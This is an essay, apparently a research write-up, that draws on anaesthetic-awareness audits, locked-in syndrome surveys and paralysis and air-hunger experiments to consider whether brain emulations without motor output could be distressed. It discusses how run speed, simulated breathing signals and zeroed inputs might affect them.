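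One of the possible cases shows why it might be rare. A young patient sat up on the operating table before surgery and tried to grab the surgeon. The team quickly gave more anaesthetic, and in the recovery room he described a dream in which he had sat up in theatre. His experience was short because he could move. Paralysis both frightens patients and delays help, so comparisons between paralysed and unparalysed patients mix the two effects. An emulation without motor output might escape the fear if it never tried to move, but help would still be delayed.

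### Paralysed with no anaesthetic at all

Most patients who are awake during surgery have some hypnotic in their blood, so they are a poor guide to an undrugged mind. The best guide is a group of 17 patients whom Cook, O'Connor and Mackay describe in the report's chapter on drug errors. Nearly all of them were wide awake when an anaesthetist gave them a blocker by mistake. An accurate copy of a waking brain would also be free of hypnotics.

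Eleven of the 17 (65%) were distressed, compared with 54% of the certain or probable cases. With so few patients that difference could be chance. The gap in later harm is wider. Seven (41%) had severe outcomes, against 24% of the certain or probable cases. Three more had moderate outcomes, four low and three none. (One passage in the chapter has all seven errors of drug preparation leading to severe after-effects, but the accompanying table gives only two of them that score.)

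The tables list 14 patients as having felt paralysed, and 11 of them (79%) were distressed. The other three felt only touch or sound, and none was distressed. All seven severe outcomes were in patients who had found paralysis distressing.

The experiences were short, with a median of one minute and a maximum of 15. In one case, an anaesthetist meant to give an anxious young patient a small dose of midazolam, a sedative, before orthopaedic surgery. The patient stopped responding. The anaesthetist took over the breathing with a mask, and two consultants came to help. The patient could hear people telling them to take deep breaths and open their eyes, but could not do either. Eventually somebody noticed that this looked like leftover paralysis and gave the antidote. The patient had expected to die, and later had nightmares, flashbacks and other symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

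Three doctors were watching this patient closely, but they took a quarter of an hour to work out what was wrong because an unexpectedly strong reaction to a sedative plausibly explained the silence. A developer whose emulation didn't respond to instructions would also have several plausible explanations.

In a similar American case that Kriss discusses, a man received a blocker in what should have been a saline flush, and could hear everything people said until they sedated him.

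These patients are an imperfect model for an emulation because they stopped breathing and were beginning to suffocate until somebody ventilated them. Some had also received suxamethonium, which can make the muscles twitch painfully. Part of their terror may therefore have come from signals in the chest and throat, and an emulation would share that part only if its developers had reproduced those signals.

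In the report's chapter on the end of surgery, Palmer, O'Sullivan and Radcliffe count 26 patients who woke too early. Twenty-two felt paralysed, and only four did not find it distressing. At the time, they seem to have been about as frightened as the drug-error patients. But their later harm was milder, with a median between low and moderate, and severe outcomes were rare. Palmer and colleagues speculate that fairly prompt recovery helped. Traces of anaesthetic may also have weakened the memory. An emulation would get neither benefit unless someone arranged it.

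### The patients who stayed calm

Pandit and colleagues report that 47% of patients had no distress, or 65 of the 138 they could classify on the Michigan scale (elsewhere in the chapter the count is 68). Some of these patients had little to be upset about. One listened for a few seconds as the surgeons discussed where to make the incision, found the conversation interesting, and later repeated it exactly.

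Others were calm in circumstances that terrified most people. Leftover hypnotic must explain some of this calm, but it can't explain all of it, because three of the 14 drug-error patients who felt paralysed were also not distressed. One young patient received suxamethonium while awake, remembered a few seconds of it, and was generally unconcerned.

Patients who stayed calm often had an explanation for their paralysis. One person felt paralysis and abdominal pain during urgent surgery and badly wanted to ask for painkillers. The pain was unpleasant, but the paralysis did not worry the patient much, because they knew that "you were supposed to be paralysed during the operation". A frail elderly patient in Palmer and colleagues' group could not move for about a minute and thought, "I'll come round soon".

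An explanation can also come from somebody else. One patient, paralysed by mistake with suxamethonium, believed they were dying of a stroke. The anaesthetist realised at once what had happened and said, "I know what's happening and I can fix it." The patient had flashbacks for two or three days and very little after that. Another patient, paralysed in the recovery room with their eyes taped shut, felt better after overhearing the anaesthetist explain the problem to a visiting relative.

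Cook and colleagues noticed a similar pattern across the drug errors. Some teams hurried to reverse the paralysis and paid no attention to whether the patient was conscious. Others talked to the patient first, and their patients had milder experiences and fewer after-effects. The chapter therefore recommends that the anaesthetist reassure the patient, then give the anaesthetic, and only then consider reversing the blocker.

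But a partial explanation can make things worse. A patient who woke paralysed after oral surgery was trying to think logically, but then heard staff mention something to "bring them round", took this to mean a defibrillator, and panicked.

All of this evidence is anecdotal, and it has several weaknesses. An anaesthetist who notices the mistake quickly enough to reassure the patient will also put the patient to sleep quickly. The panel already knew how each patient had fared when it looked for reasons. People who are calm by temperament may find it easier to think of a sensible explanation. Analysis of the whole audit found no relationship between quality of care and later harm, though the data were too thin to rule one out.

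A finding in Pandit and colleagues' own review of earlier work should also temper the optimism. Samuelsson and colleagues (2007) interviewed 46 people who had been aware. Thirty-seven felt that they had understood what was happening, and about 30 had reacted with helplessness, fear or panic. These groups must overlap, so at least about 21 people reacted this way even though they felt they understood.

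Perhaps understanding did not help these patients because "I am awake during my operation" is correct but not at all comforting. The statements that seem to have helped were about safety and the future: this is supposed to happen, it will pass, somebody knows and is dealing with it. If so, a believable promise that the paralysis will end is what protects patients.

### Five seconds or three hours

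NAP5 found no clear relationship between how long an episode lasted and whether the patient was distressed. The median episode lasted about 60 seconds for patients without distress and 180 seconds for those with it, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.405). One patient was distressed during an episode of five seconds, while another had a three-hour episode without distress.

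Duration may still matter. The distressed patients reported longer episodes, and a bigger sample might have confirmed the difference. The durations are also patients' own estimates, sometimes made years later, and fear distorts people's sense of time. The data do show that a few seconds can be enough to cause distress.

That matters for emulations because they needn't run at the speed of a brain. At 100 times normal speed, the median drug-error experience would be over in 0.6 seconds. If a developer noticed a problem and stopped the emulation after one second, the experience would already have felt like a minute and forty seconds. Spoken reassurance would fail too. The anaesthetist's sentence takes about two seconds to say, and the emulation would hear it as more than three minutes of very slow, low noise unless somebody sped up the recording to match.

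Running an emulation slowly has the opposite effect. At a hundredth of normal speed, one minute of experience takes 100 minutes, so people have time to read the logs and intervene before the emulation has experienced much. This seems a sensible precaution for the first run of a humanlike emulation, and an easy one, since large simulations tend to be slow anyway.

None of this evidence extends to months or years. Even if the chance of becoming distressed doesn't rise with time, a distressed mind suffers for longer if the emulation runs for longer.

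### People who are paralysed for years

People with locked-in syndrome are aware while paralysed for longer than patients under anaesthesia. The syndrome usually follows a brainstem stroke that cuts the pathways carrying motor commands to the body. The person can still feel, and many learn to spell words by blinking to choose letters.

In the best-known survey, Bruno and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave usable answers about their well-being. Of these, 47 (72%) described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. Unhappy respondents tended to be more anxious and less satisfied with their mobility, recreation and recovery of speech.

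Most healthy people would expect these patients to be much less happy, so the result is a good reason not to assume that long paralysis is always misery. But the survey could not include anyone who had lost even their eye movements, and those are the people most like an emulation without output. It also left out people who died early, people whose doctors had not yet realised that they were conscious, and the 77 members who never replied. Among respondents, speech was one of the differences between the happy and the unhappy. It is quite possible that communication makes the condition bearable, in which case the survey suggests that an emulation without output would be worse off than these patients.

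The neurologist Antonio Damasio suggested in *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999) that locked-in patients are calmer than expected because their brain damage blocks the signals that produce emotional changes in the body, so the brain senses less agitation in return. If he is right, an emulation with no simulated heart or gut might also be calmer. Patients paralysed by drug errors don't refute him, because a neuromuscular blocker leaves the nerves to the heart working. One of these patients remembered panic and a very rapid heartbeat.

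The surgical patients and the locked-in patients also differ in timing, because the surgical patients describe their first minutes of paralysis and the locked-in patients describe life after years of adapting to it. Pandit and colleagues call for research comparing how people respond to sudden paralysis from a stroke and from a drug, which would help connect the two sets of reports. For now, an emulation's first minutes look more like those of the surgical patients. Whether its third year would resemble the lives described in the French survey depends on whether anyone has given it a way to communicate.

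### What an emulation would know

Suppose developers copy an adult's brain and start the copy without telling it anything. Its last memory might be of lying down in a hospital. It is now awake, cannot move, and perhaps cannot see. Patients in NAP5 who were in roughly this position thought of strokes, permanent paralysis and death. There is no reason to think an accurate copy would be calmer.

An emulation's guesses about its situation would also be closer to the truth. A paralysed patient who thinks "this is permanent" is wrong, and the anaesthetist can truthfully say so. An emulation without motor output may never be able to move, and the person it was copied from may really be dead. Telling it "I know what's happening and I can fix it" would be a lie unless the developers planned to add an output or stop the run. Most of the calming sentences in the audit work only because the paralysis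 wears off.

If the emulation can hear, developers can still reassure it without knowing whether it is distressed or even conscious. They could truthfully tell it where it is, how long the run will last and what happens afterwards. The patient who imagined a defibrillator shows why they should choose their words carefully and keep stray conversation off the microphone.

A copy of a volunteer who knew the plan should start from a better position, because it could recognise its situation, as did the patient who knew that paralysis was part of the operation. The memory of the briefing has to be in the brain when the developers scan it, so the memory of a conversation five minutes beforehand might not be preserved. Knowing what is happening doesn't always prevent fear. Some of the anaesthetists who paralysed themselves were frightened even though they knew the drug well, and so were at least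 21 of Samuelsson's patients. The original's consent has some value, but the copy would experience the consequences.

Animals are the most likely subjects, since researchers will probably emulate mice well before people. Nobody can reassure a mouse by explaining why it can't move, but a mouse presumably can't conclude that it has had a stroke either. An emulated mouse would therefore be better off than a patient if distress comes mainly from frightening interpretations. If distress comes mainly from trying and failing to move or breathe, the mouse would have the same problem as the patient, with nothing to ease it.

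Laboratory practice supports the second possibility. Researchers who want to study stress in rats and mice often just confine them in a narrow tube, and the animals' stress hormones rise without the animals needing to understand what is happening. A rat in a tube can still strain against it, unlike a paralysed patient, but the response suggests that being unable to move is bad by itself.

A rat's hormonal response to confinement usually shrinks when the same kind of confinement is repeated. Familiarity may give a rat some of the calm that an explanation gives a person. An emulation could lose even this familiarity if developers restart it from the same saved state each morning, because each run would be new to it.

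## How blocked movement and breathing could cause distress

Physiologists have studied two mechanisms that might explain why a rat confined in a tube and a patient under a neuromuscular blocker both react badly to being unable to move. The brain predicts what each movement will feel like, and paralysis makes those predictions wrong. The brain also generates an urge to breathe, which becomes very unpleasant if the lungs don't fill in response. Both mechanisms depend on particular signals, which the developers of an emulation could supply, leave out or get wrong.

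### Predicting what a movement will feel like

An earthworm pulls back when something touches it, but not when it crawls over soil that touches its skin in much the same way. Pandit uses the worm to show that even simple animals can distinguish sensations they cause themselves from sensations with an outside cause. People do this too, which is why they can't tickle themselves.

The usual explanation is that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also makes an internal copy, called an efference copy. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (Vallortigara, 2021) describes this as a carbon copy that travels to the brain's sensory structures. The brain uses the copy to predict how the movement will feel. If the sensory signals caused by the movement, called reafference, match the prediction, the brain can mostly ignore them.

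As a formula, the comparison is

e = y − f(u)

where u is the command, f(u) is the sensation that the brain predicts from the command, y is the sensation it receives, and e is the error, or mismatch. Suppose that someone tries to raise an arm by 10 cm and, to keep things simple, that the only sensation involved is how far the arm has risen.

| Situation | Predicted rise, f(u) | Felt rise, y | Error, e |
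|---|---|---|---|
| The arm moves freely | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0 |
| The arm is paralysed but can still feel | 10 cm | 0 | −10 cm |
| The same, with a command to rise twice as far | 20 cm | 0 | −20 cm |
| The arm is paralysed and the person doesn't try | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Somebody else lifts the arm | 0 | 10 cm | +10 cm |
| The arm is paralysed and numb | 10 cm | No signal | Undefined |

In this model, error appears only when a paralysed person tries to move, and it grows as they try harder. This fits the account of a volunteer who compared paralysis under rocuronium to lying comfortably at rest.

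The numb arm is different because the brain receives no signal from it to subtract the prediction from. Much of what follows depends on the difference between receiving no signal and receiving a signal that the arm stayed where it was.

The prediction f(u) can also change, because people learn it from experience. If a brain learned that its commands no longer did anything, f(u) would fall towards zero and the error would shrink without the arm moving. The experiments on paralysed volunteers were too short to show whether this happens across a whole body.

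### Feeling movements that did not happen

If the brain uses copies of its commands, a command should sometimes change what people feel even when no muscle moves. Gandevia, Smith and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Motor commands can produce sensations of displacement of the hand* on six people who did not know what to expect. Each had their right hand in a frame that could rotate at the wrist, with the fingers held straight. The researchers inflated a cuff on the upper arm until the lack of blood flow had paralysed and numbed the arm from just below the elbow down, though the subjects still felt pain when their skin was pinched. The subjects pointed with their left hand to where the right one seemed to be.

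All six participants felt a phantom hand with bent fingers. When they tried to bend the wrist, it seemed to bend by an average of 21 degrees, and when they tried to straighten it, it seemed to move about 30 degrees the other way. Before the paralysis, moderate efforts in the same frame had shifted the felt position by only 2 to 5 degrees. The illusion also occurs in people whose wrist is paralysed but whose sensory nerves still work.

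This does not occur at every joint, so the table simplifies how a real arm behaves. *The contribution of motor commands to position sense* reports that muscle contractions changed where people felt their wrists to be but had no detectable effect at the elbow.

An experimenter can even supply the motor command. In their 1993 study of totally paralysed volunteers, Gandevia and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex through the skull with magnetic pulses, and the volunteers felt their wrists and fingers twitch although nothing had moved.

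Something similar happens in vision. Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011), in *Visual experiences during paralysis*, gave six awake volunteers a full dose of a blocker, ventilated them, and held their eyelids open with a soft probe. In a dark room with a single point of light, the researchers asked them to try to turn their paralysed eyes. Four of the six saw the light move in the direction they were trying to look. Three found they could steer it, and drew circles, triangles and a spiral with it. One attempted a signature, which was difficult because the light kept overshooting.

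With the room lit, only one person saw the scene move. For four of the others, a face at the edge of their vision seemed to become as clear as if they were looking straight at it. This clarity was probably an illusion, because one subject, shown an unfamiliar sentence, could read only a few words in the middle.

Partial paralysis can also distort where things appear to be. Matin (1982), in *Experiments in Visual Localization*, gave volunteers enough curare to weaken their eye muscles. A lit room looked normal to them. But when their heads were tilted back and he turned off everything except one small light at eye level, the light appeared to sink slowly to the floor. It returned to eye level as soon as the room lights came on, and he could repeat the effect as often as he liked.

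A natural explanation is that a weakened eye needs a stronger command to hold its direction, and the brain takes the stronger command to mean that the eye has turned further. The illusion did grow with the dose of curare and with the angle of the eye in the head. But Matin says his results don't settle whether the brain gets information about eye position from commands or from another source, such as sensors in the eye muscles.

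A second formula summarises these results reasonably well. Let p be the movement that a person perceives, and w a number between 0 and 1 for how much the brain relies on its senses:

p = w × y + (1 − w) × f(u)

In a lit room w is close to 1, so the scene stays still, but in the dark w is lower and the light appears to drift. If the hand is numb, w is 0 and the person feels roughly the movement they intended. This is a simplification, and it doesn't explain why two of Whitham's six subjects never saw the light move.

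In Whitham and colleagues' volunteers, as in paralysed patients, the brain sent commands to move but no movement followed. Some of the volunteers experienced this as a light they could draw with, which shows that a brain can deal with a mismatch between command and movement by changing what the person perceives.

### Pandit's theory of arousal

Pandit argues that the mismatch has a worse effect in a surgical patient. He bases his theory on the work of his neuroanatomy teacher, Guillery, who started from the brain's wiring. Sensory pathways branch in the spinal cord and brainstem. One branch connects to neurons that can start a movement immediately, and another continues through the thalamus to the cortex. The cortex therefore receives information about both a sensation and the response that lower centres have already begun.

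Guillery compared the cortex to a general who receives a message that the enemy is at the river and a squadron has gone to the bridge. If the squadron succeeds, the general can go on resting. If it fails, he has to pay attention and send new orders. Guillery also claimed that consciousness comes from this kind of arousal. Pandit calls that claim controversial, and his explanation of distress relies only on the weaker claim that mismatch arouses the cortex.

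Pandit applies this to a patient given too little hypnotic and a full dose of blocker. The surgeon cuts, and the lower centres send a command to pull away, along with a copy of that command. The muscles don't respond, so sensory feedback shows no movement. The cortex becomes more active and sends a stronger command, which also fails. In the formula, e goes from −10 to −20 and keeps getting more negative. He thinks this cycle can wake the patient fully and leave them traumatised.

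He uses the theory to explain four patterns he sees in patients under anaesthesia. One comes from the isolated forearm technique, in which a cuff keeps one hand free of the blocker, as in Schuller's study.

| Anaesthetic | Blocker | Movement in response to surgery | Movement in response to speech | Awareness, according to Pandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | With or without | None | None | None |
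| Too light | Whole body | Patient tries and fails | Patient tries and fails | Can be traumatic |
| Light | None | Common | Never | Extremely rare and not traumatic |
| Light | Everywhere but one forearm | Uncommon | Yes | Little or no memory, no trauma |

(The claim that awareness without a blocker is never traumatic is too strong, given the unparalysed patient in NAP5 who had a severe outcome.)

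Lightly anaesthetised patients who haven't been given a neuromuscular blocker may jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but none of the 300 such patients in two studies moved when told to. Patients who are paralysed except for one forearm do move when told to, at what seem to be similar levels of anaesthetic. Following an instruction takes more thought than jerking away, so Pandit concludes that the mostly paralysed patients are more awake. He suggests that they are aroused by a mismatch between the brain's commands and the lack of movement in the rest of the body. Moving the free hand as requested then gives the brain a movement that matches its command, which he suggests stops the arousal from going further.

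This is ingenious, but the data don't rule out the simpler explanation that the paralysed patients were less deeply anaesthetised. Pandit compares the depth of anaesthesia in the two groups partly by the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the EEG, with lower scores meant to indicate deeper anaesthesia. He reports that this score fell as low as 44 in paralysed volunteers who had received no anaesthetic. Muscle activity contributes to the high-frequency signals that the monitor picks up, so paralysis can lower the score while the person stays awake. A paralysed patient who scores 55 may therefore be less anaesthetised than an unparalysed patient with the same score. Pandit says that the drug concentrations were also roughly comparable, but a rough comparison between separate studies could easily miss a real difference.

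The theory is also unclear about whether a movement only has to match the prediction or also has to achieve its purpose. In the formula, the error is zero if the arm moves as predicted, but in the story about the general, the squadron also has to dislodge the enemy. An unparalysed patient who flinches from the scalpel has moved as commanded, but the surgeon is still cutting. If an action has to succeed to prevent arousal, this patient should become aroused too. Pandit replies that anaesthesia lowers the standard an action must meet, and accepts that stronger stimulation could still wake the patient. That may be right for someone under light anaesthesia, but an undrugged emulation would not have this protection if its virtual arm moved as predicted and could not stop the pain.

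Pandit finds some support for the theory in spinal and epidural anaesthesia. These techniques block sensation as well as movement, whereas a neuromuscular blocker cuts only the outgoing signal. Without sensation, there is no feedback to compare with the prediction, so there is no mismatch. Patients with a spinal block are comfortable and drowsy, as the theory predicts.

The phantom wrist finding is also consistent with this, since the subjects' hands were both numb and paralysed, and they felt movement rather than a failure to move. But patients with a spinal block also expect to be awake and have little reason to try to move their legs, so their comfort would be unsurprising even if efference copies played no part in it.

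### Does mismatch frighten people?

Pandit acknowledges that he devised his proposal after the observations it explains, and that critics could call it a "theory of convenience" that makes no testable prediction. The volunteers in studies of partial paralysis and the patients with a free forearm had been told what to expect, which might explain why they were calmer. Some neuroscientists also dispute the role of efference copies. If patients with and without a blocker turned out to move in the same ways, much of the reason for the theory would disappear.

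He may understate what the mismatch idea predicts. If mismatch arouses people, a paralysed person who tries to move should be more aroused than one who doesn't try, and more aroused than someone who makes the same effort and succeeds. Gandevia and colleagues had measured something close to this in 1993. When their paralysed volunteers tried to clench a fist, their heart rate rose by 7 to 15 beats a minute and their blood pressure by 20 to 32 mmHg. The increases were similar when the same people had actually clenched a fist before the paralysis.

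On this evidence, the effort itself is enough to explain the racing heart, and failing to move added little or nothing. However, the test had only three volunteers, and heart rate is an indirect measure of what the cortex is doing. The volunteers were also making brief, deliberate efforts that they knew would fail, and a patient struggling to get a surgeon's attention might react very differently.

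Informed people can also stay calm when completely paralysed. Whitham and colleagues' six volunteers repeatedly tried to move their eyes, and all said they felt relaxed, alert and curious. The researchers conclude that planned paralysis with good ventilation is "in itself a pleasant experience", citing Smith's 1947 paper and the 1993 paper by Topulos, Lansing and Banzett. But Pandit cites the same two papers as evidence that complete paralysis is distressing.

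Smith later spoke of drowning and panic, so he is a poor example of a pleasant experience. But Whitham and colleagues' volunteers are hard to dismiss as examples. Their mismatch may have been small, since they tried to move only their eyes and were sitting in a supportive chair. Even so, mismatch alone evidently doesn't produce terror. Pandit's account allows for this, because he says arousal may or may not be distressing, depending on the context.

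The most plausible version of the theory is therefore that trying and failing to move makes a person more alert, and that their beliefs about the situation largely determine whether the alertness becomes fear. The failed attempt can contribute to fear both by arousing the brain and by making the person realise that something has gone wrong. A patient who doesn't know about the blocker learns of the paralysis only by trying to move.

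### The urge to breathe

Anyone who holds their breath soon feels an urge to breathe that becomes hard to resist. The review *Air hunger* (2021) calls this urge a primal sensation, comparable to thirst, which signals that the body is failing to exchange gases. It evokes anxiety, frustration and fear, which push a person to relieve it.

When carbon dioxide rises in the blood, sensors detect it and the breathing centre in the brainstem increases its drive to the breathing muscles. This drive contributes to air hunger, the urge to breathe. When the lungs expand, their stretch sensors send signals back to the brain and the urge subsides. Air hunger is therefore worst when the drive is high and the lungs can't fill. Researchers produce it by raising someone's carbon dioxide while restricting how much they breathe. Low oxygen, exercise and acidic blood also make it worse.

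Healthy volunteers find the most air hunger they can tolerate much more upsetting than the most breathing work they can do.

Brain scans show that air hunger activates both limbic structures involved in fear and the insula, a fold of cortex that also responds to pain, thirst and hunger for food. The insula seems to matter for the feeling itself. *Blunted perception of breathlessness in three cases of low grade insular-glioma* tested three people with slow-growing tumours there. They breathed a fixed amount of air in time with a metronome and rated their air hunger every 15 seconds while the researchers added up to 7% carbon dioxide. Three patients are too few to show that an emulation without an insula would feel no air hunger, but their blunted perception makes it plausible that it would feel less.

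In the 1960s, physiologists proposed that people feel breathless when the brain detects that the breathing muscles are doing less than it commanded. Complete paralysis is a good test of this idea because it makes the gap between command and contraction as large as possible.

Banzett and colleagues ran the test on four unsedated volunteers, whom they paralysed with vecuronium and ventilated at a fixed rate and breath size. The gas was rich in oxygen, so a lack of oxygen could not cause discomfort. The researchers secretly varied the carbon dioxide in the gas, and the volunteers rated their air hunger every 45 seconds.

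The paralysed volunteers felt little or no air hunger when the carbon dioxide pressure at the end of each breath was about 35 mmHg, but all four reported severe air hunger at about 44 mmHg. They had given the same ratings at essentially the same levels before the paralysis, and afterwards they said the sensation had been no different.

Gandevia and colleagues got a similar result with three volunteers. They raised carbon dioxide by having the volunteers rebreathe their own air, with or without extra carbon dioxide, or by stopping ventilation. Breathlessness became severe at an average carbon dioxide pressure of 46 mmHg during rebreathing, 52 with the extra carbon dioxide, and 42 during breath-holding. None of these figures differed significantly from those before paralysis. The volunteers also could not hold their breath longer when paralysed, which they should have been able to do if the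 discomfort came from the muscles.

The lower figure for breath-holding fits the idea that lung movement brings relief, since the lungs don't move when someone holds their breath. But with only three people, the difference could be due to chance.

These results count against the old mismatch theory, because disabling the muscles did not make air hunger worse, but they don't show that breathing commands are irrelevant. In *Acute partial paralysis alters perceptions of air, hunger, work and effort*, Moosavi, Topulos and colleagues (2000) proposed that people feel air hunger when a copy of the brainstem's breathing command reaches higher parts of the brain. They partly paralysed people who were breathing about 31 litres a minute, and this changed how breathing felt even though carbon dioxide and ventilation stayed the same. Weakened muscles need a stronger command to move the same amount of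 air, which suggests that people can feel the command.

On this view, air hunger still involves a comparison, but the comparison is between the drive to breathe and the expansion of the lungs. The breathing muscles matter only because they normally expand the lungs, which a ventilator can do instead.

Someone who wakes during an operation is usually on a ventilator with normal carbon dioxide levels, so they should have little air hunger even if they are desperately trying to move. Few NAP5 patients described suffocation, which fits this. Patients who were given a neuromuscular blocker by mistake while awake could not move and also had air hunger until somebody ventilated them, which may partly explain why they did so badly later.

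### Predictions for an emulation

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions depending on how an emulation lacks motor output. These predictions are untested, and they assume that the emulation can feel and that its developers have copied the relevant circuits accurately.

| What the developers have built | Mismatch? | Air hunger? | Nearest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands are discarded but sensation continues | Yes, when it tries to move | Depends on the breathing signals | Patient awake under a blocker |
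| Commands move a simulated body accurately | Little | Little, if the body also breathes | Healthy person |
| The simulated body responds late or wrongly | Yes | Possible | People with distorted feedback |
| Input and output are both cut | Little, but perhaps illusory movement | Possible, if the breathing centre is running | Numb, paralysed hand |
| Motor regions are absent | Little or none | Possible, if the breathing centre remains | No close match |
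| The carbon dioxide signal is too high | Not required | Severe | Banzett's volunteers |
| Carbon dioxide is normal but the lungs send no signal | Not required | Some | The start of a breath-hold |

Discarding an emulation's motor commands is the closest match to awareness under anaesthesia, and the most likely to cause a mismatch between predicted and sensed movement. An emulation copied from an adult would start with that adult's predictions, so if it tried to raise its arm by 10 cm, it would expect the arm to rise that far. If its connections can change, it might gradually learn to expect no movement. If they are fixed, the same failed command will produce the same error every time.

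A network can also have commands and sensations without comparing them. Muñoz Arias's simulations of paralysed fly legs included both a command u and a sensation y, but the network did not necessarily calculate a prediction f(u).

Giving the emulation a simulated body should remove most of the mismatch if the body behaves as the brain expects. If the arm rises by 6 cm when the command was for 10 cm, the error is −4 cm. This is smaller than in paralysis, but the emulation would encounter it with every movement. The body also has to respond on time. Eon's fly exchanges signals with its body every 15 milliseconds, which is quick, but with the same interval, a brain running at 100 times normal speed would experience a delay of up to 1.5 seconds.

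Delayed sensory feedback might do more than confuse an emulation. *Neural Mechanism of Altered Limb Perceptions Caused by Temporal Sensorimotor Incongruence* reviews evidence that conflicts between movement and feedback can cause pain and other symptoms in people who already have chronic pain. Some researchers have attributed phantom limb pain to the same kind of conflict. It is unclear how far this applies to a healthy brain or an emulation of one.

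If an engineered controller moved a humanlike emulation's legs, as in Muñoz Arias's walking fly, the emulation would feel them moving in ways it had not commanded, while its own commands did nothing. The walking would look healthy, but the mismatch could be more distressing than if the legs had stayed still.

Pandit's theory implies that an emulation with both input and output cut would be fairly calm, because no feedback would contradict its commands. The phantom wrist suggests that it might even feel itself move. It could try to raise its arm, feel the arm rise, and not realise that it had no arm.

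However, the developers would have to cut every relevant input, because an emulation that could see a motionless arm would still have evidence that its command had failed. Even without a mismatch, an emulation could be distressed for other reasons, like the NAP5 patient who felt alive only in the head.

Removing the motor regions would prevent mismatch only if the developers removed the right ones. If Guillery was correct, many motor commands begin below the cortex, in areas such as the brainstem, the striatum and the superior colliculus. An emulation without a motor cortex could therefore still generate simple commands to withdraw from pain, along with copies of those commands. It might have an urge to move even if it could not plan an action such as picking up a cup.

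Developers could easily overlook the breathing centre because an emulation does not need air. If they copy a whole brainstem, they will copy the breathing centre too, and it will respond to whatever carbon dioxide level they set. In Banzett's experiment, a difference of only 9 torr separated comfort from severe air hunger. An emulation's carbon dioxide level might be a constant that is set once. If it is too high, the emulation could feel as if it were suffocating for the entire run, and it could do nothing to lower the level.

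One remedy would be to let the emulation control its own simulated ventilator. In *Self-control of level of mechanical ventilation to minimize CO2 induced air hunger* (1996), six healthy adults adjusted a ventilator to make themselves as comfortable as possible while experimenters raised their carbon dioxide. An emulation could do the same without anyone monitoring it. It would need a working output from the breathing centre or the cortex, but not a simulated arm or voice.

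Developers will find it harder to check the settings for an emulated animal. According to *Air hunger*, researchers have no accepted way to measure the sensation in animals, so nobody could compare an emulated mouse's air hunger with a real mouse's.

### What a zero means

A developer who doesn't want to simulate part of the body may fill its inputs with zeros, intending to leave them blank, but the emulated brain may interpret the zeros as information. If a joint sensor measures how far the arm has moved, a stream of zeros means that the arm did not move. A developer who meant to build the numb arm from the first table has then built the paralysed one, with an error of −10 cm whenever the emulation tries to raise it.

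The effect of a zero also depends on where it enters the model. Suppose the software simulates the oxygen sensors in the arteries of the neck, which fire faster as oxygen falls. Setting the oxygen level to zero would make these sensors fire as fast as they can, and the breathing centre would respond as if the emulation were suffocating. Setting the sensors' firing rate to zero would have the opposite effect, because their silence normally signals plenty of oxygen. But silence from the stretch sensors in the lungs signals that the lungs are not filling, so the emulation would get no relief from its urge to breathe.

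A person may still have sensations from a limb that sends no signals. The subjects with numb hands still felt a hand, and they felt its fingers as bent when they were straight. So a developer can't assume that any single value is neutral. For each input, they would need to know what signal the living sensor sends when the body is comfortable and at rest, and supply that.

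## Later trauma, and distress that is not remembered

Patients who wake under a neuromuscular blocker are usually aware for only a few minutes, but some still have nightmares about it years later. Most studies of awareness count only what patients remember, so they miss those who follow instructions during surgery and afterwards remember nothing. An emulation's memories could match its experiences even less closely, because developers could erase an episode completely or start a thousand copies that all remember it.

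### Living with the memory

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can develop after an event in which someone feared for their life and felt helpless. In their chapter of the NAP5 report, Pandit, Wang and Andrade divide its symptoms into reliving, avoidance and hyperarousal. People relive the event in nightmares and in flashbacks, which can bring back the sounds and smells of the operating theatre vividly enough to interrupt driving or work. They avoid hospitals, doctors and even medical scenes on television. Hyperarousal is a state of constant alarm, with a racing heart, sweating and watchfulness.

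One NAP5 patient remembered a conversation about ketamine, a feeling of suffocation and the pain at the start of surgery. The patient tried to cry so somebody would notice. Afterwards they had flashbacks and panic attacks, became afraid of the dark, and couldn't lie flat.

Flashbacks can also include pain. *Pain Flashbacks in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Salomons, Osterman and colleagues, 2004) describes two patients whose symptoms lasted for years and included pain similar to what they had felt during surgery, in the same part of the body. An emulation that copied this feature of memory could be in pain even if its developers had set every pain input to a comfortable level.

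Symptoms usually weaken with time, but they last for weeks in some people and for many years in others. After other kinds of trauma, they sometimes first appear more than six months later, occasionally on the anniversary of the event. After awareness during anaesthesia, the need for another operation can trigger them. Therapists can treat the symptoms effectively, for example with a form of cognitive behavioural therapy in which the patient returns to the memory in a controlled way. An emulation without motor output could not take part in this therapy or tell anyone that it needed help.

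### An odds ratio of 121

The NAP5 panel judged that 41% of patients had moderate or severe longer-term harm. The figure was 51% for patients who had felt pain or paralysis, and 25% for those who had only heard things or felt touch. Distress at the time was a much better predictor:

| | Moderate or severe harm | Low or no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed during the episode | 55 | 15 | 70 |
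| Not distressed | 2 | 66 | 68 |

Pandit and colleagues report an odds ratio of 121 for harm in distressed patients compared with the others. The odds of harm were 55 to 15 (3.67) for distressed patients and 2 to 66 (0.0303) for the others, and dividing 3.67 by 0.0303 gives 121. The risk of harm was 79% for distressed patients and 3% for the others, so distressed patients were about 27 times as likely to come to harm, not 121 times.

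The odds ratio depends heavily on the two patients who were harmed without having been distressed. With one such patient it would have been 246, and with four, 59. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 550.

That interval allows for chance but not for several likely sources of bias. The panel usually judged both distress and harm from the same account, and someone who has flashbacks is likely to describe the original event as terrifying. People who were frightened but soon recovered may never have reported it, which would make distress look more harmful than it is. The ratings of "longer-term" harm are also partly forecasts, because about half of the patients came forward within a week of surgery and the panel mostly scored harm as it stood when patients reported. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that this could have missed harm that developed later, or counted harm that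 soon passed.

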